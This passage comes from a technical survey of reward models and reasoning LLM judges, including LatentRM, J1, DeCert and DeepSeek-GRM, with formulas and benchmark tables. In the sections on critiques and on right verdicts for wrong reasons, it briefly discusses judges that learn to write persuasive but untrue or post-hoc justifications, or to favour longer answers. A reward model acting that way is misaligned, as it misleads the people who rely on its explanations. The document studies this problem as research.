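In both methods the model learns to imitate a fixed set of critiques, chosen because they look good or lead to the right grade. Neither method checks whether a critique helps the scalar layer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes helping the scalar layer the training objective. Its system, LatentRM, has two parts that both start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

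The first part, the generator, receives a prompt and all the candidate responses. It writes criteria for the task and, for each response, an evaluation and a grade from 0 to 10. The second part, a scalar model, receives all of this text. It computes each response's score from its internal state just before the written grade, so it has processed the evaluation but not the grade.

The scores give a probability for any ranking of the responses, through an extension of the Bradley-Terry model called the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response out of all of them, then the best of those left, and so on:

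$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its $k$ responses, $z$ is the critique, $y$ is the ranking and $s_{y_i}$ is the score of the response in place $i$. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.49.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the human ranking, averaged over every critique the generator might write:

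$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Optimising this directly is impractical because the gradient depends on how likely each critique is given the correct ranking. One standard solution is to train another model that sees the ranking and writes critiques to fit it. Lee and colleagues rejected this because such a model could invent justifications for any label. Their concern is consistent with Mahan and colleagues' poor results with reasoning written to reach a given verdict.

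They instead take the logarithm first and the average second. The result can never exceed the original quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Suppose two equally likely critiques lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for the right ranking. The logarithm of their average is −0.51, and the average of their logarithms is −0.65. Training raises the second number, which is a lower bound on the first.

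The scalar model can learn from this objective in the ordinary way. For each critique, training adjusts its scores to make the human ranking more probable. The generator is harder to train, because choosing words is a random step and no gradient passes back through it. LatentRM therefore treats writing as reinforcement learning. The generator writes eight critiques for each prompt, and the reward for critique $j$ is the log-probability that the scalar model gives to the human ranking after processing it:

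$$R_j = \log p(y \mid x, z_j), \qquad A_j = R_j - \text{mean}(R)$$

The advantage $A_j$ works as in GRPO, but without the division by the standard deviation. An invented example with four critiques of one pair of responses:

| Critique | Probability given to the right ranking | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.22 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
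| 4 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.71 |

The first three critiques all lead to the right ranking, so a reward based only on the verdict would score them equally. This reward is higher when the critique makes the scalar model more confident in that ranking. Both parts train at the same time, so the scalar model always learns from the kind of critique the generator currently writes. This removes the mismatch that Ankner and colleagues' second stage only reduced.

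Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three alternatives trained on the same 43,000 examples. The most informative comparison is with MultitaskRM, which has the same two parts as LatentRM but rewards the generator for the accuracy of its own written grades. Kendall's τ measures agreement with the human ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator can detect small differences in content despite differences in style, and PPE Correctness uses difficult problems with checkable answers.

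| Evaluator | Kendall's τ, held-out data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| LLM judge, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| LLM judge, trained on its grades | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| MultitaskRM | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Both hybrids beat the scalar model and the judges on all three measures. Most of the gain comes from combining text with a scalar layer, since the new objective improves on MultitaskRM by only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could be chance. The hybrids may also have beaten the scalar model partly because they saw all the candidates together and could compare them, while the scalar model scored each response alone.

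Writing a critique did not help on every test. The plain scalar model scored 64.1% on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, compared with 55.4% for LatentRM, and it also ranked held-out safety examples better.

Lee and colleagues then used each evaluator to train a policy, also Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps of GRPO. A larger Qwen model compared the policies, with a correction for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model and 56.9% against the untrained policy, so training with the scalar model seems to have made the policy slightly worse. LatentRM's policy won only 52.0% against the policy trained with MultitaskRM and 51.5% against the one trained with the LLM judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so neither lead is convincing. LatentRM's 8-point advantage over the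 LLM judge on PPE Correctness led to little or no measurable gain in the policy.

### Writing only when needed

Writing a critique wastes compute if the evaluator would have reached the same verdict without it. Two designs from 2026 try to predict when this will happen. Both are closer to LLM judges than to Critique-out-Loud, but they address this waste, which is the main practical problem with reward models that write a critique before scoring.

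Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to judge pairs of responses in two ways. In the quick mode, its first word is its verdict, A or B. If the prompt ends with the word "tie", the model reasons in writing before it decides. They trained the quick mode first, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the probabilities of A and B, and then the reasoning with GRPO.

The model always computes the quick verdict first, and two measures of confidence determine whether it goes on to reason. The first is the margin between the two verdicts:

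$$C^I = |P(A) - P(B)|$$

The second, $C^T$, is the average of $-\log P$ over the 20 most probable words other than A and B. It falls when the model gives more probability to words that aren't verdicts. The model reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training pairs that the quick mode judged correctly. For the 8B model, the threshold for the margin is 0.64, so the model would skip the reasoning if it gave the two verdicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

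| Evaluator, all built on Qwen3 8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdicts only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | nearly all |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | none |
| Reasons if both measures are low | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 22.5% |
| Reasons if the margin is low | 91.6 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 84.1 | 41.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 | writes nothing |

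Selective reasoning was as accurate as reasoning on every case, and it cut the average time per verdict from 26 seconds to 19. It saved 39% of tokens on RewardBench but only 6% on the much harder JudgeBench, where savings matter more. The rule is very cautious, sending 61% of cases to the reasoning mode and accepting a quick mistake that reasoning would have corrected in only 64 of 14,632 cases. Using the margin alone looks better for most purposes, because it saves nearly twice as many tokens and lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

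Skywork's scalar model, in the last row of the table, uses the same base model as Wu and colleagues' model and writes no critique, yet its average is only 1.1 points lower. It needed millions of preference pairs, while Wu and colleagues' model needed 20,000. Reasoning seems to substitute for a lot of labelled data, except on RM-Bench, where the reasoning model still leads by about five points.

On JudgeBench's 700 cases, reasoning corrected 180 wrong quick verdicts but also turned 127 correct ones into wrong ones. A rule that always chose correctly between the quick verdict and reasoning would have scored 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for the actual rule. Low confidence shows that a quick verdict may be wrong, but not whether reasoning will improve it.

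*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much answers agree. Its system, E-GRM, first generates five quick answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model scores each from 0 to 1 and picks the best.

On the MATH problems, 58% of cases needed no reasoning.

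| E-GRM 14B on MATH | Accuracy | Computation (trillion operations) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
| Always reasons | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
| Vote in place of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 s |
| Neither component | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 s |

Skipping unnecessary reasoning cut computation by 33% and time by 35%, and improved accuracy. Xue and colleagues elsewhere give savings of 49% and 62%, which these measurements don't support. They don't report how many tokens were saved. The scoring model improved accuracy more than the selective reasoning did, which gives some support for scoring written reasoning with a number instead of counting votes.

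These savings may not carry over to pairwise judging. Five quick answers to a mathematics problem rarely agree by chance, but when the only options are A and B, at least four of five random guesses will match 37.5% of the time. On RM-Bench, the 32B version of E-GRM scored 79.2%, about the same as the 79.1% that Wu and colleagues list for RM-R1, a judge of the same size that always reasons.

### What the text contributes

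The evidence indicates that a hybrid's score depends on what its critique says. Ankner and colleagues' model did worse when the critiques it learned from differed from those it wrote, and weak critiques made the LLaMA 7B model perform worse than it did with none. Neither would have happened if the scalar layer relied only on the prompt and response, with the critique helping only by giving the model more computation before it scores.

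Lee and colleagues looked at cases where the generator's written grades ranked the responses incorrectly. LatentRM's scalar model often ranked them correctly, and more often than MultitaskRM's did, so it doesn't simply copy the grades. It may be using better evidence elsewhere in the critique, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or relying on the responses themselves. One could help separate these explanations by replacing each critique with one written about a different response and measuring how much the scores change.

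A critique can also influence the score without being sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that judges rewarded only for the right verdict can learn to guess it without a sound critique, and adds a reward for similarity to human-written critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits a critique into separate claims and matches them against the reasons people gave. LatentRM has no such check and rewards its generator for any text that moves the scalar model towards the right ranking, whether or not the text is true. Developers should be careful about treating its critiques as explanations of its scores.

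Much of the benefit of critiques may come from training on them. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image editing both to rank edited images and to predict critiques written by GPT-5. When it scores an image, it writes no text and uses only the scalar layer. They varied the training text while keeping the 200,000 examples and their preference labels the same. The last column gives the gain in GEdit-Bench score for an image editor trained with each reward model, from a starting score of 6.42.

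| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Gain in the trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% | +0.82 |
| Neutral descriptions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% | +0.89 |
| Critiques of other examples | 68.3% | 59.2% | +0.49 |
| Critiques of the right examples | 85.1% | 69.3% | +1.00 |

Plain descriptions gave about half the improvement in accuracy, so part of the benefit comes from learning to describe what is in the images. The rest depends on evaluation, and critiques attached to the wrong examples did serious harm. The reward model gained 5.9 points on EditReward-Bench by learning from critiques, without having to write any when scoring, and the model trained with it also improved. Critique-out-Loud's gains on RewardBench were about the same size. Yang and colleagues did not test a version that also wrote a critique before scoring, and judging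 an image edit may need less step-by-step work than checking a proof. For reward models that score text, the missing comparison is between a hybrid and a scalar model that learns from the same critiques but writes none.

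## Judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before the verdict

LatentRM improves its critiques by reinforcement learning and uses a scalar model to measure how much each one helps. A judge that writes its own verdict doesn't need the scalar model if developers already know which response in each training pair is better, because a program can compare the verdict with that label. The judge reasons about each pair several times, and training makes the reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely, so nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like.

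The method works even when the responses have no checkable answer, as with advice, because a program only has to check whether the judge chose the response labelled as better. It mainly requires many pairs of responses with reliable labels.

### Training on the judge's own correct verdicts

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make such pairs without human labels. A model writes an ordinary response to a user's instruction. It then writes a related but different instruction and a good response to that one. The second response is fluent but answers the wrong question, so the method labels it "worse".

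The researchers made pairs from about 20,600 reasoning prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A judge model, Mixtral in the first round, wrote 15 judgements of each pair. The researchers kept one that reached the right verdict, or dropped the pair if none did. They trained Llama 3 70B on the kept judgements, had the trained model write new ones, and then trained the original Llama again on those.

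The judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same model scored 85.6% when trained as a judge on HelpSteer2, a set of 10,000 human annotations.

The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on hard chat pairs and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning, although all the training prompts were reasoning prompts. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The hard chat pairs include LLMBar, whose polished but off-target responses closely resemble the "worse" responses in training. The judge may therefore have learned mainly to detect when a response answers a different question, though that would not explain the gain on safety. This explanation would fit with Mahan and colleagues' finding that training on filtered judgements did not help on general instructions.

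*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, in which the judge first writes a plan for evaluating the responses and then carries it out. Like Mahan and colleagues, it uses DPO to train on failures as well as successes.

Both methods train on judgements collected beforehand. As training changes the judge, the collected judgements become less like those it would write, and its new mistakes go uncorrected until the next round. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new judgements at every step.

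### J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs of the same kind that EvalPlanner used. In 17,000 pairs, the prompt came from WildChat and the worse response answered an altered version of that prompt. In the other 5,000, the prompt was a MATH problem and the worse response was a solution that reached the wrong answer.

In one WildChat pair, the user asks whether a table can be to the right of a bag and to the left of a box if the bag is to the right of the box. The better response correctly says no. The worse response answers the altered instruction, which puts the bag to the left of the box and the box to the left of the table. That arrangement is possible, so the response says yes. A judge that looks only at style will find little difference between the two responses, because both work through the statements in order and end with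 a clear conclusion.

The judge writes five judgements of each pair and gets a reward of 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If three are right, GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.82 to each of them and −1.22 to each of the two wrong ones. With Wang and colleagues' filter, the judge would have trained on only one of the right judgements and learned nothing from the wrong ones.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried changing the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1, and the 8B judge's average over five tests fell from 61.8% to 60.4%. The drop is probably due to chance, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, so this change leaves every advantage the same. Other gaps of a point or two between J1 models may therefore also be due to chance.

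#### The order of the responses

To make verdicts depend less on the order of the responses, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. They also tested a stricter reward, which a judge earns only if its verdict is correct in both orders. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on PPE Correctness.

| Training | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
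|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, stricter reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Random guessing would be right in both orders 25% of the time, so the untrained judge was only slightly better than chance. Showing the judge both orders made little difference. The stricter reward helped more, but the verdict still depended on the order in more than a quarter of cases.

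A pointwise judge avoids the problem because it evaluates one response at a time. J1's pointwise version learns from the same pairs, without supplied grades. It scores each response from 0 to 10 in a separate run and receives a reward of 1 if the better response scores higher.

The best J1 model, built on Qwen3 32B, was trained on both pairwise and pointwise judging. As a pairwise judge, it was right on 76.8% of PPE Correctness pairs with the responses in their original order, and right in both orders on 67.0%. As a pointwise judge, it was right on 70.6% and gave equal scores on 10.5%. Breaking those ties at random would raise its pointwise accuracy to about 75.9%, so ties account for most of the gap between 70.6% and 76.8%.

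Averaging several scores removes many of the ties. Averaging 32 scores raised the 70B pointwise judge from 65.0% to 74.8%, while voting over 32 verdicts raised the 70B pairwise judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%. The pointwise form therefore looks better suited to training a policy. Comparing every pair in a GRPO group of 16 responses in both orders would take 240 calls, enough to score each response 15 times.

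#### Results against models of the same size

The table compares J1 with the base models it was trained from, with EvalPlanner, and with versions of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. These Llama models learned to reason in general but were not trained to judge. The average also covers the full PPE benchmark, which adds human preferences to PPE Correctness, and FollowBenchEval, which tests whether responses meet several constraints at once. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge had to pick the right response in both orders of presentation.

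| Judge | Average of five tests | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 54.7 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 56.2 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 61.9 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.3 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 67.4 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 73.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
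| J1 70B | 75.0 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 77.3 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 |
| J1 32B | 80.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 |

J1 beats EvalPlanner by 5.7 points at 8B, so reinforcement learning helped the smaller model. At 70B the lead is 1.8 points, which could be chance. The prompt seems to matter little. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B J1 model to plan first, as EvalPlanner does, it averaged 62.1%, against 61.8% with the ordinary prompt.

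Training as a judge also improved the Llama models in ways that general reasoning did not, since J1 beats the imitation models by more than seven points at both sizes. But J1's training improved Qwen3 32B, which had already learned to reason through extensive training, by only 3.5 points on average and 0.6 on JudgeBench. Judge training may add less as general-purpose models improve.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on the same base model and the same pairs as the 8B judge, a comparison missing from many studies of LLM judges. The scalar model averaged 66.6% and J1 averaged 69.2%, with J1 ahead on four of the five tests. (Both averages are higher than those in the table, apparently because a verdict had to be right in only one order.) The largest gain, 7.4 points, is reported for RM-Bench, but the paper's other results suggest that two column headings are swapped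 and that the gain was on JudgeBench. With the same training data, written reasoning therefore improved evaluation, but by less than the comparisons with older scalar models suggest.

#### What the judges write

J1's reasoning usually settles at around 500 tokens for a pair of responses and 300 to 400 for a single response. It often sets out criteria, works out a reference answer, and reconsiders a first impression. In one example, the problem is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Each number appears in five subsets, so the judge calculates the total as 5 × 21 = 105. It then confirms that one response reaches 105 and finds the addition error in the other.

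Whitehouse and colleagues present these habits as strategies that J1 develops, but they prompt the judge for criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer". Training may have made the judge better at following these instructions rather than led it to discover the strategies. The judge also writes the reference answer after reading both responses, and Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 copying candidates' mistakes when it worked in this order. Such copying tends to produce wrong verdicts, so reinforcement learning should discourage it.

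#### RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models

Two other projects trained judges in a similar way. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains its judge to imitate reasoning from stronger models, then uses reinforcement learning. The judge solves reasoning problems itself before judging the responses, and for chat prompts it first writes criteria to judge by. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) skips the imitation stage. Its judge can choose among many responses by running a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 responses.

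On RewardBench, Whitehouse and colleagues list RM-R1 at 91.4%, the Reward Reasoning Model at 91.2% and J1 at 93.6%. J1's lead comes mainly from hard chat pairs, where it scores 89.5%, against 83.1% for RM-R1 and 81.1% for the Reward Reasoning Model. On reasoning, the Reward Reasoning Model is about level with J1, at 98.3% against 98.1%. These figures are weak evidence of which training recipe is best, because Qwen3 32B, the model J1 was trained from, already scored 90.9% before that training.

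All of these results measure static accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues report in a 2026 conference poster that a follow-up used J1 as a reward model with good results, but testing how reasoning judges perform as rewards requires separate experiments.

### When reasoning is worth its cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared judges with and without extended reasoning. The Qwen3 models can run in either mode, so the same model judged each pair both ways. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used as the reasoning judge a version that imitates DeepSeek-R1. None of the models was specially trained to judge. The test pairs came from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

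| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Tokens used with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times as many |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 79.9% | about 4 times |

The judges without extended reasoning still wrote a short explanation before their verdict, so the comparison measures only the effect of writing more. The gain over a judge that answers immediately could be larger.

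A developer could also spend the extra computation on a larger model. Reasoning was a poor use of computation for Qwen3 1.7B, because the 4B model was more accurate without reasoning than the 1.7B model was with it. The 4B model needs a little over twice as much computation per token, while reasoning made the 1.7B model write 19 times as many tokens. Reasoning was a good use of computation for the 4B model, where it added 4.5 points, while moving from 4B to 8B without reasoning added only 0.2.

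Reasoning produced the largest gains per token in mathematics and coding. It helped little on knowledge and safety, and sometimes reduced accuracy. This matches o3-mini's results on JudgeBench.

Zhang and colleagues give three cases that illustrate the pattern. In the first, the problem is to count the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of the numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. Without reasoning, the judge mentioned that one response had miscounted the factors in 49, but preferred it anyway because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.

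In the second case, the question is why Mars looks red. One response says iron oxide and the other says copper oxide. Both modes chose the iron oxide response, so the extra reasoning did not change the verdict.

In the third case, reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The question was medical, and one of the options was to test vibration sense with a 128 Hz tuning fork. The reasoning judge criticised the better response for mentioning the patient's dominant arm and for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like this to irrelevant considerations. But the judge also treated the wrong option as correct, and that alone would have led to the wrong verdict.

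#### Choosing when to reason

Asking the model whether a pair needs reasoning does not work, because the Qwen3 models said yes on more than 99% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, called a router, to choose the mode from a numerical representation of the prompt and the two responses. The router $\pi$ maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget $C$:

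$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{verdict is correct}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le C$$

A router can fail when the pairs it meets in use differ from those in training. The method, called RACER, therefore gives more weight to training pairs on which the chosen mode fails. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict on pair $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{r}$ is the average, then the weight of the pair is proportional to

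$$\exp\left(\frac{\bar{r} - r_i}{\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$, the value used in the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. Smaller values of $\tau$ give the router's failures more weight.

For the Llama judges, the router reached 79.4% with about twice the compute of not reasoning. This was within 0.6 points of always reasoning and took half the tokens. With 2.9 times the compute, it reached 80.9%, slightly better than always reasoning. Choosing pairs at random reached only 73.0% with 2.4 times the compute, so the router had learned which pairs benefit from reasoning. Wu and colleagues' rule, which uses the judge's confidence in its quick verdict, saved less compute but did not need a second model to choose the pairs.

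### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reward for the right verdict does not depend on the reasoning that led to it. Let $r$ be the judge's written reasons, $v^*$ the right verdict and $\xi$ the pair. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = \sum_{r} \pi(r, v^* \mid \xi) = \pi(v^* \mid \xi)$$

The sum runs over all the reasons the judge might write, so the result doesn't depend on which ones it writes. Two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one finds the real error and the other prefers longer answers.

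Unsound reasons matter most when a judge evaluates responses unlike those it was trained on. A judge that prefers longer answers may choose correctly on the training pairs, then fail on a policy that learns to write long ones. Unsound reasons can also mislead anyone who reads a judge's explanation to decide whether to trust its verdict.

One remedy is to compare the judge's reasons with human-written ones, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. But human explanations are expensive, and a judge may have a good reason that the human annotator did not mention. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, which scores a judge's reasons without a human reference. For each of several criteria, the judge makes specific observations about both responses and says which one wins. It then gives an overall verdict. DeCert gives the judge's reasons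 three scores, each from 0 to 1.

- Soundness measures whether the claims are true of the responses and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures whether the reasons address what matters. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six important issues without seeing the judge's reasons, and the score is the share of these that the judge covers with valid claims, weighted by importance.
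- Decision support measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support counts criteria that the judge has not settled as if they went against its verdict. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, where each verified conclusion names a winner or a tie, the score is

$$S_{\text{support}} = \frac{1 + W_{\text{for}} - W_{\text{against}} - W_{\text{open}}}{2}$$

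Here $W_{\text{for}}$ is the total weight of the criteria on which the verified reasons favour the chosen response, $W_{\text{against}}$ is the total weight of those on which they favour the other response, and $W_{\text{open}}$ is the total weight of those still unsettled. For science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for instruction following, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. A judge that shows its choice is better on correctness and instruction following, but establishes nothing about completeness or clarity, gets (1 + 0.65 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.65. If it shows only that its choice is better on correctness, it gets 0.40.

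The overall quality of the reasons, $Q$, is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a very low score on one has a large effect:

$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{cover}} \times S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

One example question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and answers about five minutes. Qwen3 8B chose A in both its judgements, but for very different reasons.

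| Reason for choosing A | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B converted the units wrongly | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B's answer is correct, but A uses the standard rounded speed of light | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

#### What scoring the reasons changes

Sun and colleagues used the scores to choose training data for DPO, without reinforcement learning. For each pair of responses they collected eight judgements, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3 8B, and ranked them by a total score. With $O$ equal to 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

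$$\frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

A judgement with a right verdict always scores at least 0.67 and one with a wrong verdict at most 0.33, so good reasons can never make up for a wrong verdict. When some of the eight verdicts were right and others wrong, Sun and colleagues paired the highest-scoring judgement with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. When all eight were right, the verdicts alone gave no basis for preferring one judgement to another, so they paired the best-reasoned judgement with the worst-reasoned one if the two differed in quality by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs came from such cases.

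They compared these judges with others trained on the same data for the verdict alone.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on verdicts | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on verdicts | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.2% | 52.0% |

Scoring the reasons improved the verdicts of both models, although the JudgeBench gains were only 12 or 13 pairs out of 350. DeCert did not clearly beat reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict. The 8B J1 model, trained from the same Llama base but on different data, scored 73.4% on RM-Bench and 42.0% on JudgeBench.

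The extra pairs probably did more than add training data, because it mattered which judgements the method preferred. When Sun and colleagues combined the three scores with an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, the share of RM-Bench pairs that Llama judged correctly in both orders fell from 52.9% to 43.0%, below the 46.7% Llama reached when trained on verdicts alone. A small change in the scoring formula can therefore remove the whole benefit.

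The judges' reasons improved more than their verdicts. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, while vague claims that a response was correct fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. Sun and colleagues also changed an important fact in one response from each of 1,000 pairs and checked whether the judge's reasons changed accordingly. The share of reasons that changed accordingly rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This is stronger evidence than a low error rate because a judge that writes plausible but generic reasons would fail the test.

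DeCert's scores catch some faults more reliably than others. When Sun and colleagues deliberately damaged good judgements, the overall score dropped noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but only 67.4% of those with important issues removed. It also dropped for about a fifth of the judgements to which they added true but irrelevant details.

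Coverage is the weakest part because it depends on GPT-4o-mini's list of issues. On 500 human-annotated examples, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues people had listed, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. GPT-4o found no more of the human-listed issues. The coverage score therefore partly measures whether the judge agrees with another language model about what matters.

That weakness would become more serious if developers used $Q$ as a reward in reinforcement learning, which Sun and colleagues did not try. A judge that writes new reasons at every training step could learn to mention whatever GPT-4o-mini tends to list. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that sound reasons need not be the ones that produced the verdict. A judge could choose a response for its length and then write a valid argument for it, which would still get full marks from DeCert.

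## DeepSeek-GRM and other judges that write their own criteria

DeCert gives correctness the same weight for every science question, but what makes a response good varies from prompt to prompt. Several recent judges therefore write criteria for each prompt before assessing the responses.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters built on Google's Gemma 2. It receives a prompt and any number of responses, then writes three things in order:

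1. Criteria for this prompt, called principles, each with a weight such as 40%.
2. A critique of each response against the criteria.
3. A score from 1 to 10 for each response.

No formula turns the weights into a score, so the judge decides for itself how to combine the criteria.

In an early experiment, judges did not always improve when they wrote their own criteria. On the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no criteria and 75.9% with its own, while Gemma 2 rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the researchers kept only criteria that had led to a correct verdict, GPT-4o scored 77.8% and Gemma 2 scored 68.0%. The filter used the test's own labels, so these last two scores don't fairly measure what a judge could do alone, but they suggested that training a model to write better criteria might be worthwhile.

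### How DeepSeek-GRM learns

In the first stage of training, an existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each example three times. The team discarded judgements that didn't score the best response highest, and dropped examples as too easy if all three judgements were right. They also collected some judgements by telling the model which response was best. The critiques in these judgements sometimes contained shortcuts, a problem similar to the one Mahan and colleagues had found in reasoning written to reach a given verdict. The team then trained Gemma 2 to imitate the remaining 186,000 judgements, along with about a million general instruction examples.

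The second stage trains the judge with GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge writes four judgements of each example, and each judgement gets a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend directly on the criteria, so they improve only if better criteria lead to better scores.

The full model averaged 69.9% over four sets of tests: RewardBench, the two parts of PPE (human preferences and correctness), and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. A version that wrote no criteria averaged 67.5%. Reinforcement learning made about as much difference, raising the average of a model trained without the filtered judgements from 66.1% to 68.7%.

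The trained judge's criteria also helped GPT-4o, which scored 78.1% on the hard chat pairs when it used them. However, DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before it writes the criteria, so the criteria may indicate which response it prefers.

### Adding up several judgements

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses several times, in a different order each time, and add up each response's scores. As with J1's averaged scores, this makes ties rarer. A scalar model called the meta RM can also filter the judgements. It estimates whether each judgement is right, and only the half it rates highest count towards the total.

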